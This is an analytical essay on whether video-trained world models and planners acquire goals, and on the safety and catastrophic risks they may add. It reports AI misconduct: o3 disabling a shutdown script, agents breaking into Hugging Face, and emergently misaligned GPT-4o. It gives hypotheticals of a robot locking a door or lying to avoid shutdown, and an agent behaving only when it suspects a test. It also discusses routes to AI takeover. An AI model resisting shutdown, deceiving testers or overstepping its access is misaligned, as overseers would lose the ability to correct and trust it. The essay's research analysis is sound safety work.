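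The proof works like a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes lights a lamp, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the lamp lights at most k times, or it lights more than k times. A competent agent will pick the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it prefers "more than k" while k is below about 30, and "at most k" after that, then the lever must light the lamp about 30% of the time. The agent could not switch goals at the right k unless its policy contained information about this probability.

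However, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a world model. A competent agent's world model can also be inaccurate about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the 51-step agent above has an error bound of about 0.007, seven times the probability. The theorem shows that a policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

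The assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic for a robot, which can't see inside a closed cupboard. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of their environment. The requirement that the agent be competent at every goal may matter less in practice. In a small simulated environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate world models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

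The theorem therefore supports LeCun's claim that a generally capable agent needs a model of how the world responds to its actions. But it doesn't specify where that model has to come from. If an agent built around a language model could reliably carry out long tasks in some environment, and the theorem's assumptions held, it would have to contain a model of that environment even if it had never trained on video.

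The theorem does not imply the converse, that anything with a good world model is an agent. It recovers a world model from a policy whose goals are known. Turning a world model into an agent requires a goal and a way of choosing actions that serve it. In the cup example, the predictor estimated the results of three pushes, and the planner picked the medium one because the goal was (20, 0). If someone changes the goal to (35, −75), which puts the cup on the floor, the planner uses the same predictions to pick the hard push. The goal, rather than the predictor, therefore determines whether the robot protects the cup or breaks it.

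Even a goal and an accurate world model may not be enough to turn a predictor into an actor, since most of the language models that Qian and colleagues tested did no better with an exact simulator.

Richens and colleagues note that some safety researchers have proposed building passive "oracles", which would answer questions about the world without acting in it. The proposal makes sense only because a system can predict the world without being an agent. But the step from an oracle to an agent can be small. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and still couldn't move anything. Researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings and added a search procedure and a picture of the goal, which made it part of a system that picks up cups.

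## Goals: where they would come from

A goal is a ranking of outcomes that guides action. A diving judge doesn't have a goal in this sense, because the judge ranks dives but doesn't perform them. Neither does a river, which reaches the sea without ranking anything. The planner that slides a cup across a table does have a goal, because it chooses a different push when given a different target. By this definition, a system can have a goal without having feelings or wanting anything the way a person does.

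### Why prediction alone supplies no goal

Training gives one reason to think that prediction and goals are independent. Developers score a predictor only on how closely its output matches a recording, regardless of whether the recorded outcome was good for anyone. If the recording shows a cup smashing on the floor, a network that predicts the smash gets a low error, and one that predicts someone catching the cup gets a high error.

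Another reason is that a planner can use the same predictions to pursue opposite goals. It gives each predicted result a number, called a *cost*, and picks the action with the lowest one. If a developer reverses the sign of the cost, the planner picks the action it previously rated worst, although the predictions stay the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea the *orthogonality thesis*: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. In a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. They found this reassuring, since a machine would then have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Bostrom worries that a very intelligent machine might not care about people at all, which is also compatible with the thesis.

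The thesis shows only that accurate prediction doesn't require a goal. It leaves open whether training could produce one anyway. A good predictor has to represent the goals of others, because it can't predict where Ben will look for his phone without some information about what Ben wants. A network that already contains so much information about goals might need only a small change to start acting on one.

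### The cost modules in LeCun's design

The simplest way for a video-trained system to get a goal is for its designers to supply one. Customers want machines that carry out tasks, and a planner can't choose between actions without a function that scores them, so developers write one.

LeCun described how this would work in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. An actor module proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the results. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed function that measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or a broken rule. The *critic* is a trainable network that estimates future intrinsic cost. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*,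 compare the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

The critic is needed because a planner can only look a short way ahead. A robot with a third of its battery left does not yet incur a cost. But if it has often run flat far from its charger, the critic will have learned to give that situation a high cost. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the costs to suit the current task.

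LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University also include guardrail costs, which apply at every predicted step. Leaving out the critic, the planner minimises roughly

total cost = task cost(z_T) + Σₜ guardrail cost(zₜ)

where zₜ is the predicted state after step t and z_T is the last one. Suppose a robot has to carry soup across a kitchen where a child is playing. The direct route delivers the soup on time, for a task cost of 0, but passes close to the child, for a guardrail cost of 50. The longer route makes the soup slightly late, for a task cost of 4, and stays clear of the child. The robot takes the longer route, even if nobody ever trained it in a kitchen with a child.

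This is why LeCun claims that such systems would be controllable. In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its aims. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an unusual prompt can get around that training. LeCun's planner would instead have to check each plan against its guardrails before acting. According to Brown University (2026), he also thinks it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences.

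His design does have an advantage, because engineers would know where the costs are and could change them. But a guardrail can only respond to what the world model predicts. If the model misses a child behind the counter, both routes get a guardrail cost of 0 and the robot takes the direct one. The failures of physical prediction described earlier would therefore also be safety failures. Even with perfect predictions, a guardrail protects only what its designers thought to measure.

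### Why almost any goal can favour gaining resources

An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose a dishwashing robot's only objective is to minimize the number of cups still dirty at the end of the day. At noon, 60 cups are still dirty, and somebody is coming to switch the robot off.

| Plan | Predicted cost |
|---|---|
| Keep washing until switched off | 60 |
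| Lock the kitchen door and keep washing | 0 |

A robot whose objective is to wash cups could lock the door so that nobody can switch it off. Its objective doesn't include survival or power, but it can't wash cups when it is off. Similarly, money, electricity and control over people would help with many other goals.

A guardrail cost of 100 for locking the door would solve this problem. The planner might then get the same result by telling the person that somebody else has already switched it off. Designers would have to foresee each such plan or find a cost that covers them all.

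Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in 2021. As a simple illustration, suppose that switching off leads to one final outcome, while staying on leaves nine others available. If someone ranks the ten outcomes at random, then nine times out of ten the top one requires staying on. The result shows that avoiding shutdown suits most possible goals, but it may not suit the goals people will build in, because designers don't choose goals at random and could rank "off when asked" first.

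The argument also depends on a competent planner that plans far ahead, can predict its own shutdown and has the means to prevent it. V-JEPA 2's planner planned one short arm movement ahead and could only move a gripper, so resources would have been no use to it. Developers are trying to build systems that plan further ahead and have more actions to choose from, which would weaken the protection these limits provide.

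Experimental evidence of such behaviour comes mainly from language models. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. It is not clear whether o3 was protecting itself or had learned in training to work around obstacles to completing a task. There seems to be no comparable result for a planner built on a video-trained world model.

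### Byrnes and Leventov on the intrinsic cost

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks LeCun's design lacks its most important part, an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent controllable or kind. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write one.

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests several ingredients for an agent's goals, including hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out that all three could set an agent against the people who control it. If an agent is built to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can avoid running low by gaining control of the power supply. Removing hunger and pain would not be enough, because a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. Curiosity is harder to remove, because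 an agent may need it to learn at all.

The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's company rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Because it doesn't explain how to program these, Byrnes works out one possible version:

1. People watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot.
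2. Developers combine the scores into one number, with pain counting against the total.
3. They train a network to predict that number from any frame, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

If the agent strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin, and they thanked it for every dose, the network might give the scene a nearly perfect score. The people would be joyful, grateful, in the agent's company and free of pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the agent wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim it certainly would.

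There are two separate chances for error. The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike those that people scored, and the critic may misjudge plans unlike any the agent has tried. A planner makes both worse because it searches for whatever scores best. Suppose a critic wrongly gives an excellent score to one terrible plan in a thousand. Someone who picked a plan at random would rarely be affected. A planner that compares 8,000 random plans, as many as V-JEPA 2 considered before each movement, will come across at least one of these with probability

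1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

and will tend to pick it precisely because the score is wrong.

Some of the evidence for this effect comes from vision. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes (2026) points to a 2015 Google experiment in which researchers searched for images that maximised an image classifier's output. The resulting pictures were bizarre, and would have looked like static without a constraint to keep neighbouring pixels similar. The robotics survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a critic can be accurate on average and still rank the two available actions in the wrong order.

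One reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal vectors, not raw frames. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network generalise, but pointed out that people would then have to label vectors they can't read. The vectors' meaning may also shift as the world model keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. Developers could freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did for their robots, but the encoder would stop learning from new experience.

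Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposing to add an "Altruism Controller" to the design. It would track how much each kind of plan usually depends on social costs and how much on instrumental ones, such as power and resources. For example, saving energy might normally decide how a robot opens a cupboard, while people's happiness should weigh more in its plan for the day. If instrumental costs played an unusually large part in a plan, the controller would make the agent reconsider. Leventov also proposes training critics to judge whether a plan meets human standards in subjects such as ethics, psychology and science.

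He admits that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, but says that the usual methods for making AI safe don't come with proofs either. He also acknowledges that people disagree about ethics and that a network may not be able to learn these subjects by imitation. Byrnes answered that even if only one person's opinion counted, he still had no idea what code to write.

Byrnes has the stronger argument. The controller can compare social costs with instrumental ones only if the social costs already measure the right thing. In the heroin example, the plan looks good because of its social score, so the controller might not detect anything unusual.

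LeCun treats safety as an engineering problem and has compared it to the gradual improvement of turbojets. In October 2026 he said at a discussion in Seoul that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks from AI agents, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that July, he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain them. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". But an agent that breaks into another company's computers while following its instructions is close to what Byrnes worries about, because it suggests that the instructions were incomplete.

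The two disagree mainly about whether engineers will always get another try. Repeated testing works for turbojets partly because a turbojet doesn't anticipate the test. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable planner to predict that people would correct it and to act before they do. He still thinks a solution probably exists because, in his view, human brains also choose actions by planning and reward, yet most people are not ruthless.

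### Goals shaped by reward

Reinforcement learning can also produce goals, but less directly. In LeCun's design, the planner uses a cost function each time it chooses an action. In most reinforcement learning, the reward is used to adjust the network during training, and the trained network then acts without it. Different goals may lead to the same reward in training, so developers can't be sure which one the network has acquired.

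*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) cites the best-known demonstration that an agent can learn the wrong goal, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to reach the end. The agent saw the game as pictures, so the evidence doesn't depend on language models, but the agent was a small network without broad video training.

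Dreamer 4 and SIMA 2 practise in generated worlds while another network judges their success, so they could go wrong in the same way as an agent that is rewarded for reaching a coin but learns to run to the end of the level, because the coin is always there in training. Video training might help by giving an agent a wider range of situations to practise in. If the coin were somewhere different in each generated level, running to the end would stop earning the reward. But someone has to think of varying the coin's position, and a generator trained on ordinary levels may keep putting it at the end.

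Developers can even turn prediction error itself into a reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) does this to make an agent explore, using

reward = e − b

where e is the world model's error on what the agent has just seen and b is a second network's estimate of the error that will remain after learning. Suppose a screen of random static gives an error of 10 that no amount of learning will reduce. The reward there is 10 − 10 = 0. An unfamiliar door might give an error of 6 that would fall to 1 with practice, so the reward is 5 and the agent learns to try the door. A passive predictor also learns from its errors, but here the errors influence what the agent does next. The resulting drive is the curiosity that Byrnes warns about.

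A reward doesn't always create a goal in the full sense. The network may instead learn a collection of habits, such as "run right" and "jump over gaps", and follow them without comparing outcomes. The coin experiment fits that description too. Byrnes accepts that this can happen but expects developers to keep working until their agents pursue long-term goals, because difficult projects require such goals.

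### Goals copied from people on film

A predictor might also behave as if it had a goal because the people in its training data have goals. Video shows people rescuing one another, cooking, competing and stealing. To predict what a burglar does next, a model has to represent something like the burglar's aim. If a robot then carries out the predicted movements, it will act on that aim for as long as the model continues the scene.

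A goal borrowed from a character would depend on the prompt and might disappear with it. The strongest evidence that training can make such a character persist comes from language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including statements that AI should enslave humans. One explanation is that the training strengthened a villainous character the model had already learned from text. No one seems to have run a similar experiment on a video generator used to control a robot.

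Ordinary footage gives some reason for optimism, because a robot that does what people in kitchen videos usually do will mostly make dinner. Byrnes excludes today's language models from his main argument for a similar reason, since he thinks they choose their actions mostly by imitating people. The same reasoning applies to VPT's first Minecraft policies and DreamZero, which learned from human demonstrations. It doesn't apply to Dreamer 4, which improved through reward, or to the V-JEPA 2 planner, which searches for actions. Cosmos Policy is in between when it chooses among several human-like movements.

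Imitation protects less reliably when people ask for something no human has done. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues imagine using a pure predictor by describing a situation and asking what would follow. A user might describe a brilliant research report and have the model write it. But the model may predict that a powerful AI wrote the report, and then imitate that AI, including any harmful intentions.

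A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the model initially gives AI authorship a probability of 1%. It also estimates that an AI would produce work of the requested quality half the time, and people one time in a thousand. Once the prompt specifies that quality, the probability of AI authorship becomes

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

The same could apply if somebody asks a video model for footage of a surgical technique beyond any surgeon's ability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for work that people could plausibly have done. Their paper mainly concerns language models, and its argument about malicious AI authors is theoretical.

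### Goals that nobody intended

The remaining possibility is that training for accuracy produces a goal by itself. In 2019, Hubinger and others described one way this could happen. A network that has to predict goal-directed behaviour, such as a chess player's moves, may learn to search through options internally because that is an efficient way to make the prediction. If that search came to serve a goal of its own, the network would contain a learned optimiser, which they called a *mesa-optimiser*.

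Networks can learn to look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a chess network called Leela internally represented moves it would make later in the game, even when it picked its current move in a single pass. But Leela used this look-ahead for the task it was trained on, choosing good chess moves, so the finding doesn't show that a network would use the ability for another purpose.

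Training on recordings also makes it hard for a network to keep any goal other than prediction. The network's output can't change the next frame of a recording, so it can't reduce its error by manipulating anyone. If it distorts its predictions to serve another goal, its error rises and training tends to undo the distortion. A network could avoid this by predicting accurately until developers deploy it, but only if it already had a long-term goal and could predict that its situation would change. Byrnes considers such cases unlikely in systems with separate world models and critics, and no one seems to have demonstrated one in a video model.

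Predictions that influence events are a more practical concern. Imagine a screen in a stadium that shows a video model's forecast of whether the crowd will rush the gates. Suppose a forecast of 50% makes people uneasy enough to rush half the time, while a forecast of 90% alarms them so much that they rush nine times out of ten. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If q is the forecast, the average squared error is q(1 − q):

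0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

If developers keep whichever version scores better in use, they will keep the one that causes more stampedes. This selection favours models that act as if they had a goal of frightening people, even though nobody gave them one.

Training can teach a model to influence events for a better score only if its output affects the events that determine that score. V-JEPA's training has no such feedback because the videos are already recorded. Feedback would arise if developers published a model's forecasts and then rewarded it for accuracy, or if they repeatedly selected the most accurate version in use. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues showed in small simulations that selecting among learners can favour those that change their environment to improve their own scores. Stuart Armstrong has suggested scoring only forecasts that nobody has seen, so that a model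 can't improve its score by influencing people.

### Keeping the world model and leaving out the goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, proposes to avoid most of these problems by not building an agent. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first is a world model that generates possible explanations of the data. The second uses those explanations to answer questions, and gives probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world and would not choose actions.

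Both LeCun and Bengio rely on a world model that is separate from any goal. LeCun adds objectives so that the system can act, while Bengio leaves them out and has people decide what to do with the answers. Bengio's design is also meant to estimate whether a claim is true, not just whether someone would write it. If that works, it would reduce the danger of imitating a malicious author, because the system would no longer have to continue a document in the author's voice.

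Bengio also suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block it if that probability is too high. People would still have to say what counts as harm, though they could do so in words instead of code. An agent that can try thousands of plans may also find one whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates, as in the calculation about the critic.

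A more basic difficulty is that customers will often prefer a system that acts, and developers can add a planner to a passive world model with fairly little effort, as the V-JEPA 2 experiments showed. Bengio's proposal therefore depends partly on companies or governments deciding to keep some systems passive. He and his co-authors had also not tested it or shown that a very capable world model would stay free of goals.

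### Whether anyone would notice

If a system acquired a harmful goal, people might look for it in the system's plans. A person or another program can read a language model's chain-of-thought, though it isn't always a faithful account of the model's reasoning. V-JEPA 2 instead predicts the results of its plans as long lists of numbers. Parmar notes that such internal representations lack a direct physical interpretation, which makes them hard to audit.

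DreamZero's robot usually did what its generated video showed, so a supervisor could in principle watch the video before the robot moved. This is an advantage of predicting pixels that LeCun leaves out of his case for JEPA. But a video of the robot walking to a door wouldn't show why it was going there.

Researchers could train another network to turn a latent plan into pictures or text, as Leventov suggests. That network would be most reliable on the kinds of plan it had trained on, and might turn an unusual one into an ordinary-looking scene. Wu and colleagues read a maze position from BAGEL's internal activity, which shows that small networks can recover some facts accurately. However, the researchers knew they were looking for a position and could check the results against the true positions, whereas nobody has a similar set of correct labels for hidden goals.

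People can also put a system in a tempting situation and see what it does. For this to work, the system must not realise that it is a test. Parmar argues that a good world model could help an agent recognise one, and describes the resulting behaviour with a rule that amounts to this:

If P(test) > τ, do what the testers approve of; otherwise pursue the hidden goal.

For example, suppose an agent gains 1 point by misbehaving unobserved and loses 9 if testers catch it. It does better by behaving whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above 10%, so τ = 0.1. If testers secretly stage one in five of its opportunities to misbehave, and the agent can't tell which, the chance of a test is 20%, so it behaves.

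Now suppose that 95% of the staged scenes contain some flaw that the agent can detect, such as an odd shadow, and that real scenes never do. When the agent sees no flaw, the probability of a test falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.2%

and it misbehaves. Generated worlds could supply testers with dangerous situations that nobody would want to stage for real, but drift and incorrect physics might reveal them as fake. An agent with a more accurate model of the world would be better at noticing these faults.

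Parmar did not test this, but measured how far a small disturbance to a world model's input spreads through its predictions. The evidence for test recognition comes from language models. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a small group of people. Recognising a test is not evidence of a hidden goal, since a model may behave differently in a laboratory because people in its training data do.

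In LeCun's design, engineers could test the critic without deceiving the whole agent. They could feed it an internal state directly, such as one in which the off switch is out of reach, and see whether its cost estimate falls. They would still have to think of the right states to try and find the vector that represents each one.

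## Capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk

A video-trained model could contribute to a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful goal, by helping a person who has one, or by making a mistake that somebody relied on. In each case the relevant comparison is with AI agents built on language models, which already exist and are improving quickly. If such an agent can already write a damaging computer virus, a video model that learned to write the same virus would add nothing. What matters is a difference:

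added risk = P(catastrophe with language and video models) − P(catastrophe with language models alone)

Nobody can estimate either probability well, but the comparison at least excludes dangers that would exist anyway.

A video model could add a lot of risk without being very capable overall, if it helped with a step that language models are bad at. Suppose a harmful project has a planning stage that succeeds 90% of the time and a hands-on stage that succeeds 5% of the time. The whole project then succeeds 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05). Perfect planning would raise this only to 5%, while raising the hands-on stage's success rate to 10% would double it to 9%.

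### What language-model agents can already do

Language-model agents can already attack computer systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models involved can process images as well as text, but there is no sign that predicting video contributed to either attack.

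Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading language models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting experiments. The paper's own trial, described below, found a much smaller benefit in a real laboratory. So language models already help a good deal with work done at a computer, and a video-trained model has more room to improve on them in physical work.

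### Robots that could replace human labour

AI systems depend on people to run power stations, mine raw materials and make chips. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, proposed forecasting when that dependence will end. She calls a population of AIs *self-sufficient* if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

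The argument that video training brings this point closer has four premises.

1. AI needs human labour to survive, and general-purpose robots could replace it.
2. The main thing holding these robots back is poor control, and not poor bodies.
3. Video training would greatly improve their control.
4. Companies would build enough of them.

Some evidence supports the third premise. DreamZero outperformed robots built on language models, although on one robot it finished fewer than a quarter of its unfamiliar tasks. The argument is weakest on robots' bodies, which Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks poor control is probably a bigger obstacle than hardware. Lee replies that no robot hand comes close to a human one, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He also doubts that robots will soon be durable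 enough and cheap enough to repair. If he is right, a better predictor would help only a little, because video doesn't record touch and training on it can't make a robot's motors stronger.

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast from a low base. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 22,000 in the first half of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier, and may ship more than 50,000 by the end of the year. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report with a higher count, more than 40,000 for China alone in the same six months. For comparison, companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026).

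Few of the humanoids do useful work yet. El Diario Web reports that 33.6% are used for entertainment, 27% for data collection and research, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on durability. Suppose manufacturers make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year. By the end of 2036 they will have made

50,000 × (2¹¹ − 1) ≈ 102 million

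which is near the lower of two figures that Lee gives for replacing human workers, 100 million and a billion. If the robots never broke, ten years of doubling would be about enough. But if each one lasted a week, like the unreliable robot Lee describes, only about a million would be working at any one time in 2036.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. He expects specialised machines to do most of a job while a person does the last 1%, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. Sergey Levine is more optimistic about robots. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was five years. But he expects robots to start with narrow tasks and to work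 alongside people. An AI system that relied on such machines would still need a lot of human labour.

However, AI might not need robots to take control. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories. An AI in control could instruct workers through earpieces and watch through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks sustaining AI this way would take tens of millions of people. Cotra asks whether robots could reduce that number to thousands, in which case an AI might need only a small group of people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly.

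Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, compares a huge population of AIs without bodies to skilled humans on another planet attacking civilisation over the internet. He thinks both should worry us. Cotra also considers it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Capable robots would therefore add more to the risk of extinction than to the risk of losing control, which language-model agents alone might cause.

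### Hands-on laboratory skill

Making a biological weapon takes manual skill as well as knowledge. The concern is that novices who get the knowledge from language models still fail because they lack the skill, and that a video-trained model could teach them the skill or give it to a robot. The argument also depends on other obstacles, such as getting the materials, not stopping them.

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of language models directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory, attempting five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and leading language models, which ran without the filters that normally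 catch dangerous biological questions.

Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show a difference either way. The language models seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of people with them succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

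Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model. The researchers suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text. But these ratings were participants' opinions, and everyone in the trial could use YouTube, so the trial doesn't show how much the videos helped.

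The trial also gives reasons to doubt that more visual instruction would make a large difference. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was expected to be difficult because people usually learn the necessary skills from a mentor. Participants did much worse on a task that required choosing the right genetic sequences and materials, where the language models often gave wrong answers. Training a model on even a large amount of laboratory video might not make it any better at this.

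The least supported step is that a video-trained model would teach novices much more than existing videos do. All the participants in the trial could watch demonstrations, but about 94% didn't complete the core tasks. A model that watched someone's hands through a camera and corrected mistakes might be more useful, but the trial did not test this. About 60% of the participants with access to language models uploaded pictures for the models to analyse, and those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

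A skilled robot could do laboratory work itself, so nobody would need to be taught how. But V-JEPA 2's robot grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts, and laboratory work can require far more precision. Laboratories also already have specialised machines for measuring and moving liquids, which don't need video training.

These results may understate what current AI can do. The language models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes about sequences, which would increase the risk from language models and leave less for video to add. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could do the whole job themselves.

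### Weapons that navigate without GPS

Claims about military uses of world models mostly come from policy papers, not experiments. Tran (2026) makes several of the strongest in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tran acknowledges that no comprehensive assessment of the subject exists yet.

Drones rely heavily on GPS and have trouble when an enemy jams it, as often happens in Ukraine. Some then estimate their position from their own speed and direction, but small errors add up. A drone that is one degree off course will be about 175 metres to the side after 10 kilometres. Newer drones try to match what their cameras see to the terrain below. Tran argues that a world model would let a drone build a richer picture of its surroundings from its own sensors and steer by it.

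This is plausible, but she describes no test of a drone that navigates this way. The main competition is also older navigation systems rather than language models, whose strengths have little to do with steering an aircraft. In the 1980s, before GPS was fully working, American cruise missiles already navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored maps. A world model would probably make such navigation cheaper and more adaptable.

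*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026), argues that cheaper autonomous systems could give poorer countries and groups a military advantage. It also calls American leadership in world models an urgent national security priority. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, so she has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

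This pathway is weakest at the step from better drones to a catastrophe. Better navigation makes a drone more likely to reach its target, but doesn't make its weapon more destructive. Mass death would require enormous numbers of small drones or much more powerful weapons, and the states that have such weapons can already deliver them by missile.

Zhang and colleagues describe a more indirect route, in which two countries give their drones different amounts of freedom to act. Because each keeps its rules secret, neither can tell whether a sudden manoeuvre by the other side was a human decision or an automatic response. In a crisis between nuclear powers, misreading such a manoeuvre could be disastrous even if the drones did little damage. Zhang and colleagues present this as a possibility and report no evidence of how likely it is.

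### Simulated weapons tests and attacks on industry

Tran's most ambitious claim is that world models could let less capable states "rapidly develop advanced weaponry". States with established weapons programmes already use simulators, but each covers one kind of system and relies on decades of real test results. A general world model could in theory simulate many kinds of physical system, so a state would need data and computing power more than test sites and specialists. Tran accepts that the state would still have to check the model's predictions against reality.

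This argument assumes that a model can make accurate predictions in conditions that hardly anyone has recorded, and the evidence is against that assumption. Kang's video generators failed even on simulated balls when the speeds were outside the range in their training data. The extreme conditions inside an advanced weapon differ from ordinary video much more than an unusually slow ball does. A country with extensive test data could train a better model, but countries with that data have the least need for a substitute for testing.

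Language-model agents can already write and run conventional simulators, which calculate their results from known equations. These agents may therefore do more than video models to spread the ability to simulate weapons. Neither kind of AI provides the test results engineers need to check whether a simulation is right.

According to Tran, the hard part of attacking a factory or power plant through its computers is understanding the plant well enough to cause a particular physical effect, rather than gaining access. This has sometimes taken states years. She thinks a world model trained on industrial data could make it easier, although attackers would still have to study the specific target.

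If so, the two kinds of AI would complement each other, with a language-model agent breaking into the computers and a world model predicting what changing the settings would do. But the world model would have to learn from temperature, pressure and other sensor readings, which ordinary video doesn't contain, so the risk comes more from world models in general than from video training.

Attackers lack an accurate model of the target. Tran quotes LeCun, whose company hopes to build such models, as saying that no technique yet exists for modelling a whole jet engine, steel mill or chemical factory. The necessary data usually belongs to the plant's owner and mostly records normal operation, with few examples of failure. An attacker who stole the owner's model would not need to collect the data, so this risk could grow if companies build good models of their plants and protect them badly. Even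 then, most attacks would damage only one site.

### Unlimited worlds for training agents

World models could also increase risk indirectly, by making other AI systems more capable. Agents need varied environments to practise in, and building these by hand is slow. SIMA 2 has improved by practising in worlds generated by Genie 3, and Tran expects that world models could eventually supply as many new environments as developers want. If agents learned general skills in generated worlds and could use them elsewhere, some of those skills might be dangerous.

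Language-model agents can already easily practise many of the skills that matter most for cyberattacks, because developers can run real software and have a program check whether the agent succeeded. Practising in a generated city adds little. It would mainly help agents learn to move and handle objects, so this pathway matters mostly for robots and drones.

The doubtful premise is that skills learned in generated worlds carry over to the real one. A larger number of worlds does not necessarily help, because worlds from the same model can share the same mistake. Suppose an agent estimates some physical quantity by averaging over n generated worlds. If b is the error that all the worlds share and σ² is the variance of their independent errors, the expected squared error is

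b² + σ²/n

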